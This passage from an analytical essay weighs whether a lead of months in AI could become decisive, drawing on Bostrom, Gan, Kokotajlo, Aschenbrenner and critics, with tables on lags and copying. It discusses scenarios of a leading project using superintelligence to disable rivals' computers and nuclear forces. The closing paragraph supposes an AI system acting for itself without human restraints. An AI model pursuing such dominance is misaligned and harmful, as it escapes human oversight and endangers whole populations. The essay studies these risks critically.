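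Sytsma also tested intervention by the follower once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth prevented a hundredfold gap in 12 percent of cases with self-improving AI and 93 percent without it. The model does not explain how a country with a fifth of its rival's income would impose such measures. It also leaves out alliances and war and keeps the strength of copying constant. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some runaway leads would settle at a very large but finite size.

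### Bostrom's six-month lead

Bostrom's version of the argument is about months rather than decades. He treats the speed of AI progress as the effort and skill applied to improving AI, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. At what he calls the *crossover*, the AI system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next.

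In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and only three more to reach strong superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The leading project starts six months before its nearest rival.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Crossover | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| Strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 |

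The follower never falls more than six months behind. But when the leader finishes in month 12, the follower is still three months short of the crossover and improving its AI mainly with human effort. The leader then has six months to disable the rival project.

Bostrom gives another numerical example of how quickly the gap in capability could grow. In it, AI capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The table applies the same equation to a follower that is always six months behind, with the leader's capability at the crossover set to 1.

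| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

If capability had kept doubling every 18 months, the ratio would have stayed at 1.3. A constant lag therefore produces a growing ratio only if the growth rate is rising. The equation assumes that AI keeps getting easier to improve, which can't continue forever. If improvement became harder in proportion to AI's ability, progress would be steady and the leader's percentage advantage would shrink.

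Bostrom collected the lags in the nuclear and rocket races, which ranged from one month to five years, to compare them with how long the rise from human level to superintelligence might take. If the rise takes days or weeks, a leader with even a one-month lead finishes before the follower starts. If it takes decades, a five-year lag leaves many projects rising at the same time, and none may get far enough ahead to dominate. Nobody knows even roughly how long the rise will take, so the historical lags don't yet help predict whether one project would dominate.

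### What faster copying changes

The follower in Bostrom's example copies nothing after the race begins. Suppose instead that it can copy each of the leader's advances after a fixed delay.

| Delay in copying | Follower's crossover | Follower's superintelligence | Follower's position in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months before the crossover |
| 3 months | Month 12 | Month 15 | At the crossover |
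| 1 month | Month 10 | Month 13 | 2 months past the crossover |

With a delay of one month instead of six, the leader has only a month to act. That might still be enough if superintelligence were useful immediately, for example to shut down the rival's computers, but it would not be if the leader first had to build a new kind of army.

Copying has limits of its own. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

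*T* = ln(1 + *dG*/*s*)/*d* months,

where *G* is the gap, *d* is the share of it that copying closes each month, and *s* is the speed of the follower's own research. Copying contributes less as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. A follower that is six months behind can therefore need a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely.

For the follower to take exactly a year to catch up with a paused leader, copying must have supplied about 80 percent of the follower's earlier progress. That share would be 94 percent for a lead of four months and 58 percent for a lead of eight. In the fuller version of the model, a follower that overtakes a paused leader has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's normal speed. Even after a three-year pause, the leader would restart and reach the final milestone first. But if the follower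 had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

The lead of four to eight months in Gan's paper, dated November 2026, comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The range is an assumption about a leader and a follower, not a measurement of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Any measurement would depend on the milestone, as it did for ICBMs. A country could be six months behind in its public models and much further behind, or not behind at all, in the ones it keeps for its own researchers.

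### The case that a short lead could be decisive

Critics of Bostrom often object that no project could out-invent the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo (2019) replies in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the leading project would not have to, because it can use everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret.

Suppose nine projects make ten discoveries a month each and publish half of them, while a tenth makes twelve and publishes none. The tenth project gains 57 discoveries a month, its own 12 and the 45 the others publish. Each of the others gains 50. The tenth project pulls ahead although it makes less than an eighth of all the discoveries.

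Kokotajlo argues that at several points in the last 300 years, a great power could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead. He estimates at least a 30 percent chance that some project in such a world would gain the ability to dominate, but he describes the argument as one analogy among many and says he is not very confident in it.

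The comparison probably makes a short lead look stronger than it would be. The Germany of 1939 would have crushed the armies of 1910 because it had already built its tanks and aircraft and trained people to use them. A project a few months ahead in AI might have 30 years' worth of new designs but only the factories it could build in a few months.

Kokotajlo's evidence about secrecy also needs a qualification. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But much of that time went into finding uranium and producing plutonium. A spy who copied a finished AI model would have a working product, at least on suitable computers.

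Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a stronger claim in Situational Awareness (2024), predicting that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, and if AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of months might be enough. He thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find the rival's submarines and mobile missiles, tiny drones would sabotage its weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

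The Gulf War is weak support for this, because the coalition would almost certainly have won without its newest weapons and Iraq had no nuclear bomb. Aschenbrenner also mentions an Iranian attack with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent. If all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the other three would have caused nuclear explosions. His argument is that superintelligence would do far better than any defense so far. This may be true, but the historical cases can't show it.

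He does not assume that the United States would keep its lead. In 2024 he thought China could build power stations faster and steal American methods easily, so he wanted much tighter security at American laboratories.

### The case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would give the leader control. If AI has many levels of ability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would have to get many levels ahead, which they think could be hard. Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller gains. Rivals can also *distill* the leader's model, which means using its answers to train their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that better algorithms could outweigh these effects, especially if AI itself discovers the algorithms.

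Stealing the leader's model may be the simplest way to catch up. In 2025, leading AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level means protection against a determined and well-funded state. If that is still roughly right, one successful theft could erase a leader's advantage, although the thief would need the computers and skill to use the model and improve it.

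Manufacturing is another obstacle. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think slow progress in robotics could prevent AI from producing them quickly. Ding's argument that general-purpose technologies take decades to spread through an economy also suggests a delay. In the window formula, *L* + *D* − *P*, this delay increases *P*. Suppose the follower gets superintelligence six months after the leader (*L*) and needs six more to build defenses (*D*). If the leader needs 18 months to build enough weapons (*P*), the window is minus six months, so it never opens. If hacking alone could disarm the rival, *P* would be close to zero and the window would last a year.

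A rival that already has nuclear weapons can retaliate without catching up in AI. The leader would have to be confident of stopping nearly every warhead, and the United States never had that confidence during the Cold War. AI would therefore have to remove the remaining uncertainty as well as locate more of the rival's weapons.

The rival might also attack first. In the 1940s some Americans wanted the leader to strike the follower, but in an AI race the follower would have the stronger motive. It could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers before a decisive system was ready. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal to use this threat as a deterrent, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each side does not seek dominance because the other could wreck its most important AI facilities.

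Sabotage would work only if the rival knew when to act. American analysts expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came, and an AI project has no uranium mines to photograph. The leader might pass the crossover before anyone outside noticed. Bombing a nuclear power's data centers would also be extremely dangerous for the attacker. Sabotage is therefore a real limit on a slow, visible lead, but it limits a fast, secret one much less.

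Even a false belief in a decisive lead could cause a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that a race driven by the hope of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would endanger the United States. They recommend making AI systems harder to disrupt and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, drawing partly on the measures that stabilized the Cold War. American fear of a missile gap that did not exist supports their worry, because it led to an arms build-up.

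### Which historical brakes would still work

Some scholars object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison, lists their main reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single kind of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

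That is a good defense of using the comparison for policy ideas, but it gives less support for using the comparison to predict how long a lead would last, because the differences affect what slowed the leader or the follower in earlier races.

| Brake in earlier races | Whom it slowed | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce uranium and plutonium | Mostly the follower | Advanced chips and electricity |
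| Time to build weapons in quantity | Mostly the leader | Time to build robots, drones and interceptors, but not software |
| Secrecy | The follower | Secret methods and guarded models |
| Skill that engineers can't write down | The follower | Experience in training and running large models |
| Fear of nuclear retaliation | The leader | The same nuclear weapons |

Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material in AI, since a country needs huge numbers of them to train and run the most capable models, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But a trained model is easy to copy, while every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. Export controls could therefore slow a follower that has to train its own model more than one that steals a finished model. The second follower would still need chips to run the stolen model, and with fewer chips it could run fewer copies than the leader.

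Aschenbrenner expected this brake to be fairly weak. In 2024 he wrote that China could already make chips with a third to a half of the performance per dollar of comparable American ones, although he was unsure how many it could produce. Chips are also harder to control than weapons-grade uranium because they have many ordinary uses.

Limited factory capacity would slow a leader that needed armies of robots, but not one that could win by hacking or persuasion. Bostrom likewise expects growth to be slower when it depends on building new computers and machines than when it comes from better software. Robots that build other robots could later ease this limit, but existing factories would have to make the first generation.

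It is hard to predict how well secrecy would protect a lead in AI. A stolen model would give away more at once than the drawings of a bomb, and it could help the thieves understand how to use it. Gilli and Gilli think the need for years of experience has protected stealth aircraft, and a stolen model would weaken that obstacle. Ord expects rival teams to stay close behind even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. But if the decisive phase took only three months, the leader would need to keep its secrets only that long, and the United States kept the details of the atomic bomb from the public for longer.

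A government's reluctance to use its lead could also be weaker in future. Moral and practical concerns held Truman back, and Bostrom adds that people who might seize power can also be restrained by the fear that their own allies will turn on them next. An AI system acting for itself might have none of these restraints. A government controlling an AI system would still have them, but it might find the choice easier than Truman did if it could win without destroying cities.
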